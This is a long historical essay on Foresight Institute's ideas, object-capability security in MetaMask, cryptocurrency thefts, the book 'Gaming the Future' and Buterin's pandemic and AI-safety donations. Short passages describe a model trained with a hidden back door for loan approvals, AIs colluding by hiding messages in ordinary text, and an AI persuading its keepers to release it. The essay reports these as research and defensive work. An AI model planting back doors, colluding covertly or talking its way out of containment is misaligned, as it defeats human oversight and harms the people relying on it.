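Ana could get the same protection from an ordinary approval by setting it at exactly 50 tokens. The capability design adds protection when one program passes its powers to another. The app could give a payment service a reference that lets it spend 5 of the 50 tokens but never the other 45.

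In the white paper, Buterin described a savings wallet that limits damage in a similar way. Alice and her bank can each withdraw up to 1 percent of her money a day alone, or any amount together. A thief who stole her key to a wallet of 1,000 tokens could take 10 on the first day, while Alice asked the bank to help her move the rest. Buterin gave no source for this design, which might occur to anyone familiar with daily withdrawal limits on cash machines.

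### Hardened JavaScript and MetaMask

MetaMask started as a browser extension written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. A JavaScript application usually contains many packages written by strangers. In ordinary JavaScript, any package can alter the built-in objects they all share, so one malicious package can change how the rest of the application behaves.

Miller worked on this problem at Google in Caja, a project that confined untrusted code inside web pages. He also sat on the committee that sets the JavaScript standard. According to *Google Caja*, a recollection by a former member of the project, his advocacy led directly to `Object.freeze`, a command that makes an object unchangeable. The command is now a standard part of the language, so JavaScript programmers can use part of this work without having heard of capabilities.

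Miller then moved to Agoric, which took its name from the 1988 papers. On July 27, 2018, Agoric (2018) released Secure ECMAScript (SES), which programmers now call hardened JavaScript. SES freezes all shared objects. As Agoric's *October 2021 Newsletter* (2021) explains, it also withholds powers such as access to timers unless somebody grants them, and it can run code in separate compartments.

By 2019, MetaMask was using capability ideas in a new permission system it labeled OCAP, short for object capability. From August to November that year, the security firm Least Authority examined the system and CapNode, a related tool by MetaMask co-founder Dan Finlay. The firm's report, *MetaMask Permissions System + CapNode* (2019), describes two critical faults.

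A malicious package could replace the built-in object through which the wallet learned a user's answer to a request, making the wallet record "yes" when the user clicked "no". The auditors wrote a working test that demonstrated the attack. MetaMask then froze that object at startup, before other packages load. The auditors recommended completing SES and LavaMoat, a tool that gives each package its own sandbox, to stop the whole class of attacks.

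The other critical fault came from a weakness of capabilities themselves. CapNode represented each power by a random number, and any program that learned the number could use the power. The numbers also had only half the intended randomness, so attackers with enough computers might have guessed one. MetaMask doubled the randomness and began keeping a separate list of powers for each connection, and the auditors accepted these changes as a partial fix.

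The two groups went on to cooperate more closely. In a grant proposal listed by Goverland, developers working on hardened JavaScript reported that they had met weekly with MetaMask's engineers, including Finlay, since 2020. In October 2021 Agoric publicized its work with MetaMask. On September 12, 2023, MetaMask's owner, Consensys (2023), opened Snaps to the public, starting with 34. Snaps are small add-ons from outside developers, and MetaMask runs each one in isolation so that it can't take over the wallet.

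Agoric's *MetaMask Snaps Launch With Hardened JavaScript Under The Hood* attributes that isolation to the framework the company developed for its own network. Least Authority agrees that MetaMask used Agoric's SES and describes the approach as object-capability programming. The firm is not an entirely independent source, because its founder, Zooko Wilcox, gave a seminar to Foresight's group. Endo, the open-source project that publishes the shared code, lists both Agoric and MetaMask as relying on it. Agoric's chief executive, Dean Tribble, told Blockworks for *Inside the code choice that connects MetaMask with the Cosmos ecosystem* that his team had worked with MetaMask's founders before. *ocap and endo resources*, a reading list that ends with MetaMask's guides to Snaps, recommends Miller's writing on capabilities, including a chapter of the 2000 paper.

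These sources show that MetaMask drew directly on Miller's work, since it reuses his company's code and the people involved confirm the connection. Foresight's role is less clear. According to Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future Ch. 1,2*, Miller is a senior fellow of the institute, but he developed the code at Google and Agoric. Duettmann thanks Finlay for extensive comments on a draft of the book. Finlay had already written CapNode by 2019, so the draft cannot have introduced him to capabilities.

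MetaMask has since moved toward the kind of permission in the ticket example. In August 2025 Consensys Diligence's *Metamask* (2025) reviewed a Snap that lets an app request a specific permission and grants it a more limited one. In June 2026 MetaMask released a wallet that lets AI agents trade without asking their owner each time. In *MetaMask Handed AI Agents the Keys to DeFi*, a post on a cryptocurrency company's blog, Amobi (2026) considered the wallet's limits more important than its autonomy. The limits include spending caps and a list of services an agent may use. An agent that trades for its owner within limits is close to what Miller and Drexler imagined in 1988.

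### Theft as a test of security

Foresight's book treats cryptocurrency as a testing ground for secure software. Duettmann describes it as so hostile that "insecure software dies quickly", leaving only the survivors. She hopes that systems tested this way will eventually replace today's insecure ones.

The failure of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, seems to support her. The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016, and Gnosis, a prediction market company, proposed using futarchy to choose its investments. In June an attacker took about a third of the money. When someone withdrew, The DAO sent the money before reducing their balance to zero. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another, and The DAO kept paying because the balance had not yet changed. The fund collapsed within weeks.

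In his white paper, Buterin had discussed code that paid out money before updating the balance. He correctly explained that if an attacker made the program run out of computing fees between the two steps, Ethereum would undo the payment. He did not consider an attacker who requested another payment before the program updated the balance. Developers learned to reverse the order of the steps or to block repeated calls. But in July 2023, thieves used repeated calls to attack Curve, a trading service. Some of Curve's programs were written in a language whose built-in protection against such calls was faulty, and the fault had gone unnoticed for about two years.

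A program's survival is evidence that it is safe, but not proof. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 100 programs have a hidden flaw, and thieves have a 30 percent chance each year of finding any given flaw. After three years, about 17 flawed programs remain (50 × 0.7³) alongside the 50 sound ones. Theft has reduced the unsafe share from half to about a quarter, but customers still cannot tell which programs are unsafe, and each new version of a program may bring new flaws.

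The largest theft came in February 2025, when thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a smart contract that released it only when several people signed. The contract came from Safe, a wallet project that had started at Gnosis. Gnosis co-founder Martin Koeppelmann gave a seminar to Foresight's group.

The thieves broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the JavaScript on the website where Bybit's staff prepared payments. The staff saw a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The contract worked as designed, since enough people had signed. It had survived for years, but that record did not extend to the website, which the thieves had changed two days before. Bybit covered the loss and stayed in business despite the size of the theft.

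A defender of Foresight's claim can reply that Bybit lost its money through the parts around the contract, and that the contract itself passed the test. Duettmann calls cryptocurrency an inspiration for building secure software all the way "from the foundations to the user", but does not call it secure as a whole. Bybit's loss is a good argument for building software that way. But the reply narrows the claim considerably, because ordinary customers depend on the website and the developer's laptop as much as on the contract.

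Miller's methods would have helped only in part. Freezing JavaScript's shared objects would not have stopped thieves who could rewrite the page's code. A wallet that let the page request ordinary transfers, but never a change in who controlled the wallet, would have blocked this trick, but the thieves could still have disguised a large transfer as a small one. To catch that, Bybit needed a trustworthy display of what its staff were signing, or a delay that the signers could not waive even if they all agreed.

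## 2017–2023: Foresight's workshops, the Intelligent Cooperation group and its book

Miller's software reached Ethereum's users because engineers reused it. His ideas about AI and society, which he developed with Peterson and Duettmann, spread through a 2017 paper, a series of workshops, a seminar group and the 2022 book *Gaming the Future*. Founders of cryptocurrency companies joined the discussions. It is fairly easy to trace what Foresight took from these founders, but much harder to trace the reverse.

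### The paper of 2017

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, contains much of what later became the book. Foresight presented the research at a colloquium on catastrophic risk at the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 2017.

They paired two distant dangers with two near ones. Engineered germs are one kind of molecular machine, so a defense that could stop hostile nanotechnology would stop them too. Likewise, today's hackers do only a small part of what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do to a computer. They used AGI to mean AI that is better than people at every intellectual task. Defending against present-day germs and hackers is therefore useful in itself and good practice for the distant dangers. They thought by far the most urgent job was to rebuild the software of the American electric grid with object capabilities. They cited an estimate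 by the insurer Lloyd's that an attack on the grid could do up to $1 trillion of damage.

Peterson and colleagues developed their view of AI largely in reply to Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried most about a single AI improving itself so quickly that it takes over the world, and he wanted its designers to give it the right goal beforehand. Peterson and colleagues answered that designers with that much control could also stop the AI from taking over, and that they should use their control to spread the technology among many parties, who would keep one another in check. They thought Bostrom was trying to build a perfect dictator, and they drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who had questioned whether there must be a single ruler.

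This answer works only if designers have such control. If a company cannot make one AI pursue a harmless goal, it has no obvious way to make many AIs respect one another's consent.

The authors considered civilization to be a superintelligence already, because it solves problems no single person could. They also thought it had no overall goal that someone could get wrong. They borrowed a thought experiment that Miller and Drexler had published in 1988, in which someone passes problems and rewards through a window into a sealed box. A box of algae and fish can do little except turn light into chemical energy, a box with a person in it can solve many more problems, and a box with an industrial civilization in it can solve more still. The authors wanted AIs to join civilization as further participants, under checks and balances like those of the US Constitution. They admired its framers for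 concentrating on preventing tyranny instead of designing an ideal state, and called this approach "depessimizing".

Ethereum was their example of security that people had adopted. They believed that researchers had known since the 1970s how to build largely secure computers, but buyers would not pay for them. A method that cost even 3 percent more was hard to sell. Chips that nobody could secretly tamper with would deliver at most a tenth of the performance for the money, and they reckoned that Ethereum was at least ten thousand times costlier than those chips. People used Ethereum anyway because its value came from being hard to cheat.

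The authors cited Buterin once, for his July 2016 announcement of the "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's software that undid the theft from The DAO. They called the fork "a terrible precedent" because it meant people could overrule contracts that were supposed to be final. Foresight's authors were therefore reading Buterin and disagreeing with him more than six years before his essay on d/acc.

### Three workshops on AI

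On August 10, 2017, Foresight gathered 22 people in San Francisco to discuss how soon AGI might arrive and what governments should do about it. Most worked on AI or its safety, at places such as OpenAI, Google Brain and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and nobody represented a cryptocurrency company. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann (2017) reported estimates from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of 0 came from counting civilization, or some primitive program, as AGI. Many participants thought AGI could well arrive within 25 years, and the group took seriously the possibility that it would take only 5 to 10.

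They disagreed about whether several developers of AGI would be safer than one. Supporters of a multipolar world pointed to totalitarian governments as a warning against concentrated power. Opponents argued that if several powers have conflicting goals, and each occasionally gets a weapon that the others cannot yet stop, each has a reason to attack before it loses its advantage and a rival gains one. They thought such a world might be safe in the long run only "if defense dominates offense".

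This is very close to Buterin's later view that decentralized arrangements do well where defense is easy. Duettmann recorded the idea in a Foresight report six years before his essay, but as an objection to the kind of world that she, Peterson and Miller favored.

The participants also discussed using smart contracts to enforce agreements on AI. A country would put its secrets under the control of a program, which would publish them if the country broke its promises, so the country would lose more by cheating than it gained. Duettmann noted that a flaw or a hacker could wrongly set off the punishment, and compared the plan to the doomsday machine that strategists discussed during the Cold War.

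The 2018 meeting was larger, with 51 listed participants, and focused on China and the United States. This time some of them worked in cryptocurrency, including Matthew Liston of ConsenSys, which owns MetaMask. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report with the same main title as the first, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) were more doubtful about smart contracts. They thought it might be impossible to write a contract that covered every case, or to connect it to events outside the computer. A blockchain could still record each country's actions so that nobody could secretly alter the record.

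They were more hopeful about prediction markets such as Gnosis, which could pay for safety research. Suppose a share pays $1 if somebody solves a problem by a certain date, and costs 10 cents because few people expect that to happen. A researcher with a promising approach could buy 10,000 shares for $1,000, solve the problem and collect $10,000. Researchers who each solved part of the problem could all profit, whereas a prize usually goes to one team. The authors also saw that such a market could reward crimes in the same way.

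Their most practical advice was for AI safety groups to approach cryptocurrency holders, many of whom cared about privacy and disliked surveillance, and whose wealth "may dwarf even traditional funding sources". Foresight already accepted donations in cryptocurrency, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. By this point Foresight saw the cryptocurrency community as a source of funds as well as technology.

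On June 20, 2019, Foresight held the third meeting, again in San Francisco, with 53 people on the list. Pindar Wong of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative suggested that AI chips issue "proof of training" tokens when developers trained models by agreed methods. A sudden jump in the number of tokens would be a warning to everyone that a developer was pulling ahead. The scheme would not detect developers who used other chips.

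In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues (2019) also summarized a session on a draft of the book, so its main argument existed more than four years before Buterin's essay. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compared their plan with Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal to build many specialized AI services instead of one general agent. Their plan also had to work if some of those services became agents with their own goals.

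Hanson led a session on a future with many AIs. Participants thought the most urgent question was whether small groups are really becoming able to kill more and more people, as people assume. They suggested checking the assumption against history, for example by asking whether medieval societies spent a larger share of their wealth on offense. Both Intelligent Cooperation and d/acc depend on that assumption.

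### The seminar group

The Intelligent Cooperation group began meeting online around the end of 2020. Its opening session is undated, but in it Miller mentioned the SolarWinds hack, which became public that December, and Foresight dates the recorded seminars that followed to 2021. The group met monthly to hear talks based on draft chapters of the book. The organizers wanted to attract people building decentralized technology and offered them "support both moral and material".

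Miller told the first session that blockchains let people test new forms of government with little harm, whereas experiments on real societies have often killed many people. He expected most of these experiments to fail and a few to become important. Somebody asked where people were already using smart contracts, and the answer was finance and digital collectibles, and "not much else… yet". The reply to a question about drawbacks mentioned miners, who run the computers that add entries to a blockchain and so have a lot of power over which transactions go through and in what order.

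In the book's acknowledgements, Duettmann thanks 29 people for giving seminars. They include the economists Vernon Smith and Tyler Cowen, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Many of them brought ideas they had published or built long before, and Foresight had already used several of those ideas:

| Speaker | What the speaker already had | Foresight's earlier use of it |
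|---|---|---|
| David Brin | Two-way transparency, from a 1998 book | One of three models of monitoring in the 2017 paper |
| Robin Hanson | Prediction markets | A way to forecast AI in the 2017 paper |
| Gernot Heiser | seL4, the core of a highly secure operating system | The best example of secure software in the 2017 paper |
| Anthony Aguirre | Metaculus, a forecasting website | A way to forecast AI in the 2017 paper |
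| Martin Koeppelmann | Gnosis | Markets for establishing facts (2017) and funding research (2018) |

The group had borrowed ideas from these five before the seminars and continued to do so. There is much less evidence that the speakers took ideas away. The book's acknowledgements list what people contributed, and Duettmann had no reason to list what they learned. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had the most contact, since he also attended the 2017 and 2019 workshops and won a prize that Foresight helped to run. But his institute was working on AI risk before the first workshop.

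The economist Glen Weyl is the speaker with the most obvious connection to Buterin. In 2018 the two published a method of funding public goods with Zoë Hitzig. Weyl could have told Buterin about the group, but their collaboration began before the seminars.

### The argument of *Gaming the Future*

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller first published the book on the newsletter service Substack. They held a weekly book club for paying subscribers on Sundays in May and June, and sent a printed copy to those who paid most. In October 2024 Duettmann began publishing a simpler version on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI. Both versions present civilization as a game that each generation inherits and passes on.

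One person may want to grow a garden and another to explore new worlds, and future AIs may want things that people find very strange. Nobody knows enough to rank all these goals, so the book looks for rules that let everyone pursue their own.

They choose consent as their rule because each side of a voluntary deal expects to gain. If a bicycle is worth $50 to Maya and $120 to Tom, and she sells it to him for $80, she gains $30 and he gains $40. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The sale qualifies only if it harms no one else, such as a neighbor Tom hits while riding. Duettmann therefore calls consent a rule of thumb.

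A "Paretotopia" is the future that a long series of such changes could lead to. Duettmann credits the main ideas to Miller, working with Drexler. The usual word in the book is "Paretotropian", which adds the idea of a tropism, a plant's tendency to grow in a certain direction.

The authors expect growth to make conquest less attractive. Suppose two countries each have 50 units of wealth, and a war would leave the winner with 80. If cooperation would raise the total to 1,000, a country that got only a tenth would have 100, more than it could win by fighting. Their 2017 paper quotes a more extreme version from the investor Jaan Tallinn, who calculated that a single galaxy would provide 50 star systems for every person alive. This reasoning assumes that people care how much they have in absolute terms. A government that mainly wants more than its rival would still refuse a tenth of the total.

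**Contracts.** People who all want the same thing may fail to get it because each waits for the others to pay. Alex Tabarrok, another of the speakers, designed a contract for this problem in the 1990s. Suppose a well costs $10,000 and is worth $150 to each of 100 villagers. An organizer asks each villager to pledge $100 and promises that if anyone refuses, everyone who pledged will get their money back plus $5. If the other 99 pledge, a villager gains $50 by joining and nothing by refusing. If someone else refuses, a villager who pledged still gains $5. Pledging is the better choice either way, so the village gets its well and the organizer pays no bonuses.

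A smart contract could hold the pledges and the bonus money, so the villagers would not have to trust the organizer. The authors became less confident in such tools between the two editions. Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game*, the overview chapter of the Substack version, said that blockchain "makes institutions incorruptible" and that smart contracts "democratize the right of contract". In her summary for LessWrong, Duettmann dropped the blockchain claim and wrote that smart contracts "might" democratize the right of contract.

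**Physical defense.** Consent means little to someone whom others can kill, and a small laboratory might one day make weapons that could kill millions. Preventing this requires monitoring, and the 2017 paper proposes a way to do it without a police state. Its authors expected a government that watched everyone to abuse its power. Brin's two-way transparency would limit the abuse but leave nobody much privacy. They preferred automatic monitors that show people what they detect only if it meets conditions everyone has agreed to in advance. A monitor on a DNA-printing machine, for example, could report only orders that matched a known plague.

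They pointed to an early attempt by William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency. His ThinThread program kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. The program ended just before the September 11, 2001 attacks, and its eventual replacement lacked these protections.

The monitors would also watch one another and act immediately against any that malfunctioned. The authors used Drexler's term "active shield" for the complete system. They wanted its designs to be public and all countries to switch it on together. No single country would control it, but the monitors together would have "an effective monopoly of force".

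The most serious objection to this plan concerns the period before the shield is running, and the authors raised it themselves. Countries will be able to design such machines years before they can build them, and whichever builds them first could attack before the others are ready. Even a peaceful country might then attack out of fear that its rival would. This is known as a Hobbesian trap. In the following illustration the numbers show how good each outcome would be for country A:

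| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10 | 0 |
| A attacks | 6 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both wait. But if A thinks there is a chance *p* that B will attack, waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*) to A on average, and attacking is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Attacking is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds. If a surprise attack were more decisive and worth 9 instead of 6, that threshold would fall to one-third. B can make the same calculation, so the more one country fears an attack, the more reason the other has to fear one too.

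The authors replied in 2017, "We see no simple answer to this challenge," but still thought that switching on the shield together would require the least trust in any one institution. In the 2019 summary, Duettmann raised the same objection against people who wanted one dominant AI, because other countries might start a nuclear war to prevent it. The remedies she listed included mutual defense pacts and developing AI in ways that spread its abilities among many parties. A pact that reduced the value of a surprise attack from 6 to 3 would raise the threshold from 67 to about 78 percent, which would make war less likely but would not remove the trap.

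**Digital defense.** Both kinds of cooperation need secure software, because hackers could turn a shield into a weapon and most contracts now depend on computers. The authors did not expect anyone to replace the world's software all at once, so they hoped for a "genetic takeover", a term from biology for a new system that grows up inside an old one and eventually replaces it. Personal computers replaced mainframes, the large central machines companies had relied on, in this way.

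They expected thieves to speed this up by destroying insecure cryptocurrency software, but became slightly less sure of the result each time they described it. In the 2017 paper they wrote that only "bulletproof" systems survived. That November Duettmann added "(so far)" before "bulletproof", and after the 2018 meeting she and her co-authors wrote "apparently bulletproof".

They favored software like seL4 for the foundations, because it comes with a mathematical proof of its security and has withstood a team of expert attackers. The proof holds however clever the attacker is, so they expected it to hold against AGI too, provided that the hardware worked as described. They answered Bostrom's point that an AI could instead persuade its keepers to let it out by writing that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us" and suggesting experiments to test this. This is one of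 their weaker replies, because a misleading web page later fooled Bybit's staff, and a proof about software doesn't protect people from that.

If there are many AIs with different goals, the authors expect most of them to get further by trading than by fighting, as most people do. They acknowledge that the result could instead be "a winner-takes-all arms race". Both sides of the later dispute over competing AIs have argued about which outcome is more likely.

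Trade protects people only while they have something to offer, and in 2017 the authors expected AGI to make human labor nearly worthless. They also expected an extremely fast-growing economy to make property very valuable, so they revived Inheritance Day, an idea from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. On a chosen day, everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. They preferred this to taxing the rich because nobody would lose anything they already owned. They wanted trusts to hold most of the shares and release them gradually, so that people who had never managed property could learn how. They admitted that nobody knew how to define an equal share of space.

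### The workshop of July 2023

Foresight held a technical workshop on cryptography, security and AI in 2022 and a larger one on July 10–11, 2023, at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller invited sixty researchers, engineers and funders to the second workshop (*2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, 2023). Attendees came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Protocol Labs (the company behind Filecoin) and several smaller blockchain companies. Sponsors including the Filecoin Foundation and Agoric paid for junior researchers to attend. Buterin was not on the list of participants.

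Jan Leike described OpenAI's new plan to build an automated researcher that would help control superintelligent AI, and asked the audience to look for faults in it. OpenAI had promised the project 20 percent of its computing power. Matjaz Leonardis, from Oxford, showed how cryptography could also be used against the people who rely on AI. Whoever trains a model to approve loans could build in a back door, so that a small secret change to an application would get it approved. They could hide it in choices that look random, so the bank would not notice.

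The participants then formed working groups and voted for the most promising projects. One winning group wanted to build software that maps the arguments in articles, podcasts and videos. Another planned a personal AI assistant that would protect its owner's privacy. The group could adapt an existing model on the owner's device, or train a new one with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person.

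The third winning project, on collusion between AIs, mattered most to the book's argument, because AIs can't keep one another in check if they secretly cooperate against people. The group considered how AIs might hide messages inside ordinary text, and whether lasting identities and private channels would make collusion easier. It proposed replacing AIs frequently, giving them varied goals and adding other AIs to supervise them. The group also recognized that these measures might prevent useful cooperation, and that tools for detecting secret messages could be used for surveillance.

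The other four groups worked on governance, positive uses of AI, defining boundaries that machines could respect, and proving identity online. The identity group suggested that computers stop trying to tell people from AIs and check only whether the sender of a message has permission to send it. This is close to the principle behind object capabilities, which Miller discussed in a talk at the workshop.

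After two days of work, all of these were still proposals. Foresight also started a grant program in 2023 for security and cryptography, safe interaction among many AIs, and brain research that might make AI safer.

### Reception among blockchain projects

Juan Benet of Protocol Labs recommended the book, and his company took part in the 2023 workshop, but this does not show what he or his colleagues learned from the book. IXO, a blockchain project that records the results of organizations' work and turns them into digital tokens, has described the book's influence in more detail. In an article in IXO World, the project's online publication, the writer recalls being invited to a Foresight workshop on *Gaming the Future* when GPT models were "just beginning to catch people's attention".

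The author writes that the book's thinking "is built into IXO". The article repeats the book's comparison of civilization to a game, its concern for "future players" and the word "Paretotropian". By the standards set out earlier, IXO's vocabulary was inherited directly, because there is testimony, attendance and a word that people are unlikely to have invented twice.

The evidence that the workshop influenced IXO's software is weaker. The author lists digital identities, tamper-proof records, AI agents that check claims, and rules that organizations can enforce through smart contracts. All of these suit the book's argument, but the author names no feature that IXO added or changed because of the workshop, and writes that the project's commitment to voluntary cooperation "aligns perfectly" with the book. IXO may have recognized its existing plans in *Gaming the Future* and adopted the book's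 language to explain them.

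## 2021–2023: Cryptocurrency fortunes reach pandemic defense and AI safety

In their report on the 2018 workshop, Duettmann and her colleagues advised AI safety groups to seek money from cryptocurrency holders. Within three years, very large cryptocurrency donations were arriving. The largest began with a marketing stunt, in which the creators of a joke currency sent half of its supply to Buterin. He gave part of it to Covid relief in India and part to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Some of the money for India came back to him, and he was spending it on vaccines and other defenses against disease a year and a half before he wrote about d/acc.

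### The Shiba Inu windfall

Someone known only as Ryoshi created the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu as a joke about Dogecoin, itself a joke. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send tokens to it, so Buterin could not refuse when Ryoshi sent him half the supply. Shiba Inu's promoters could then advertise Ethereum's co-founder as its largest holder.

According to DL News' *Vitalik’s $1bn crypto maze*, Buterin usually sold such gifts quickly, but these tokens were harder to sell because they sat in a "cold" wallet, whose key he kept off the internet. By May 2021 they were worth about $7 billion on paper, and he wanted to get rid of them before the bubble burst. He bought a $200 laptop to set up a new wallet for his other savings. Malwa (2026) adds in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* that Buterin phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit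 number from a paper in his closet. He had to add it to a second 78-digit number from his backpack, so a thief who found only one paper could not use it.

He then destroyed most of the tokens by sending them to an address that nobody can open. According to DL News, he destroyed about 40 percent of the total supply and gave about 5 percent to CryptoRelief, the Indian fund, which leaves about 5 percent for the Future of Life Institute. Unchained reports that he destroyed 90 percent of the tokens and donated 10 percent, but those figures fit less well because they leave nothing for the institute. Buterin also sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's currency, and gave $50 million of it to GiveWell, which recommends charities. He made another gift, worth about $4 million, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

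### Paper value and cash

A token's price is what the last buyer paid, and the next buyer may pay less. If one token has just sold for $100, a holder's ten tokens are valued at $1,000. But if the highest bidder will pay $100 for one, the next $90, and so on down to $10, selling all ten raises at most $550. Buterin expected a much steeper fall, with the price crashing after the first million dollars of sales.

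Both charities did far better than he feared. The trading firm Wintermute sold CryptoRelief's tokens in batches without taking a profit. The reported value of the second gift comes from InfluenceWatch, which profiles American nonprofits.

| Recipient | Reported value | Cash raised | Share of reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoRelief | $1.02 billion | $464 million | 45% |
| Future of Life Institute | $666 million | About $500 million | 75% |

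The institute may not have sold its tokens any more skillfully. Fortune (2021) reported that the price fell by a third after the gift to CryptoRelief became known. A one-third drop would reduce $1.02 billion to about $680 million, so the two gifts may have contained nearly the same number of tokens, valued at different prices.

The cash came from people who bought the tokens, and the currency's market value fell by nearly $4 billion. One existing holder complained to CryptoRelief's volunteers that people's "life savings are melted". Another trader objected that Buterin's use of the tokens had made a worthless currency look respectable.

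Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, started CryptoRelief in April 2021, when Covid was killing thousands of Indians a day. The money was harder to spend than to raise because Indian law restricts foreign donations, so Nailwal registered a company in the United Arab Emirates and paid mainly charities licensed to receive money from abroad. One rural charity spent its $51,800 on generators and oxygen equipment, which its founder says saved at least 20 lives.

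By early 2023, about $58 million, roughly an eighth of the cash from the tokens, had reached 60 organizations. Another $274 million was held in cryptocurrency wallets and $41 million in a Puerto Rican bank account. CryptoRelief had returned $100 million to Buterin.

### Balvi's vaccines and clean air

CryptoRelief announced the return of $100 million from Buterin's SHIB donation on January 28, 2022. Buterin was not Indian and could spend the money faster, on projects that CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022) describes as "higher-risk higher-reward." He co-founded a fund called Balvi to choose the projects with help from science advisors.

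Balvi announced its first grants in May 2022. The Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, or RaDVaC, received $2.5 million for open-source vaccines, whose designs other laboratories can use. UNSW (2022), an Australian university, announced $4 million for EPIWATCH, its early-warning system for epidemics. EPIWATCH relies on "open-source intelligence", here meaning the study of public information.

Later grants focused on airborne disease. Blake's *Funding Will Pave Way for Widespread Indoor Deployment of Germicidal UV Disinfection* describes a $9.4 million gift to the University of Maryland for research on disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light. In March 2023 Buterin gave $15 million for an institute on airborne disease at the University of California, San Diego. He told the university that the world needed "more open-source scientific research" on airborne germs and pollutants, according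 to the Times of San Diego (2023).

In June 2023 CryptoRelief provided about $90 million more. Buterin and Nailwal said they would insist on "maximal viable open-source" for whatever they funded, and they prioritized indoor air and long Covid. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* quotes Buterin's comparison with cholera, which cities stopped by cleaning their water.

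The open-source rule partly addresses Nielsen's worry about attackers who deny a vaccine to the other side, because nobody can withhold a recipe that is already public. Someone could also use openly published research to make a disease worse, and the word "viable" leaves room to withhold such research.

Despite the openness about the science, the fund's own spending was hard to follow. Buterin had announced $38.4 million of grants by early 2023, but less than $4 million of the first $100 million remained in Balvi's wallet. Anyone can see on a blockchain that money has left a wallet, but the public learns what it paid for only if someone discloses it.

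### How far Covid shaped Buterin's idea of defense

Buterin opened *d/acc* in January 2025 with the imagined pandemic of 2042, and most of the protections in it resemble projects that Balvi had supported:

| Protection in the 2042 story | Similar project that Balvi funded |
|---|---|
| Analysts detect outbreaks early from social media | EPIWATCH |
| Any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions | RaDVaC |
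| Buildings filter and ventilate their air | Research in Maryland and San Diego |

Buterin's story depends on layers of protection that each work imperfectly. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect four others and clean air halves this to two. If 60 percent of people wear a mask or stay home when their detectors tell them to, and this prevents 90 percent of the infections they would cause, the average falls to 2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 0.92, and the epidemic dies out. Without clean air the average would be 1.84, and the epidemic would grow. Clean air lets the epidemic end even though 40 percent of people do nothing, so no government has to force them. Buterin thought the compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates of the Covid years had caused a political backlash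 that might last for decades.

The dates also suggest that his Covid work came first. When Balvi made its first grants in May 2022, Buterin suggested that the future of biological defense was decentralized, open and collaborative, as CoinGape paraphrased him. This was a few months before the Oxford paper on differential technology development and 18 months before his own essay, so he already held the biological part of d/acc when he adopted the general principle. In March 2026 he presented a Balvi-funded vaccine from the Indian company PopVax as d/acc in practice, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. That is weaker evidence, because by then he had a reason to fit his earlier work under the new name.

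Covid does not explain all of d/acc. Buterin already favored decentralization as a founder of Ethereum, and he was giving money to reduce the risks of AI in 2021, before Balvi existed. But those gifts went to groups that wanted to make AI itself safe or to reduce many kinds of catastrophic risk, while Balvi let him fund protective technology and see what it could do.

Foresight's influence on this part of d/acc looks small. In 2017 Peterson, Miller and Duettmann also wanted to defend against engineered pathogens, but mainly with automatic monitors. Balvi mostly funded ways to live with a pathogen that was already spreading. Buterin shared their wish to avoid a police state, but he could have learned that lesson from the pandemic, and he had a different technology in mind.

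### The Future of Life Institute's share

Before the gift, the institute showed Buterin a plan that covered all the major threats to humanity, as well as work on peace and on improving public knowledge. He expected the institute to raise $10 million to $25 million from the tokens.

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million grant program and thanked "Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community". Shiba Inu Grants would fund research and education, and Buterin Fellowships would support students and young researchers, including computer scientists working on AI safety. The institute cited Covid as proof that civilization is fragile and copes better with risks it has planned for. The $25 million matched the size of the gift Buterin had expected, about a twentieth of what the institute raised.

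The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537 million at the start of 2022 to $11.6 million at the end, according to its accounts. It lost $151 million on its investments that year and gave $373 million to other charities, including the new Lightcone Foundation. Kindora, a database of grant-makers, lists a $162.6 million grant to establish Lightcone. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but 2022 is almost certainly correct, because Lightcone took in $163.3 million that year according to Siviq, which compiles tax filings.

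Some of the money later returned to the Future of Life Institute. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 list $45.2 million from Lightcone, 99 percent of the institute's revenue. The institute's executive director also sits on Lightcone's board. Buterin's tokens had raised about $500 million of the $537 million the institute held in 2022, so his gift was very probably still funding most of its work in 2025.

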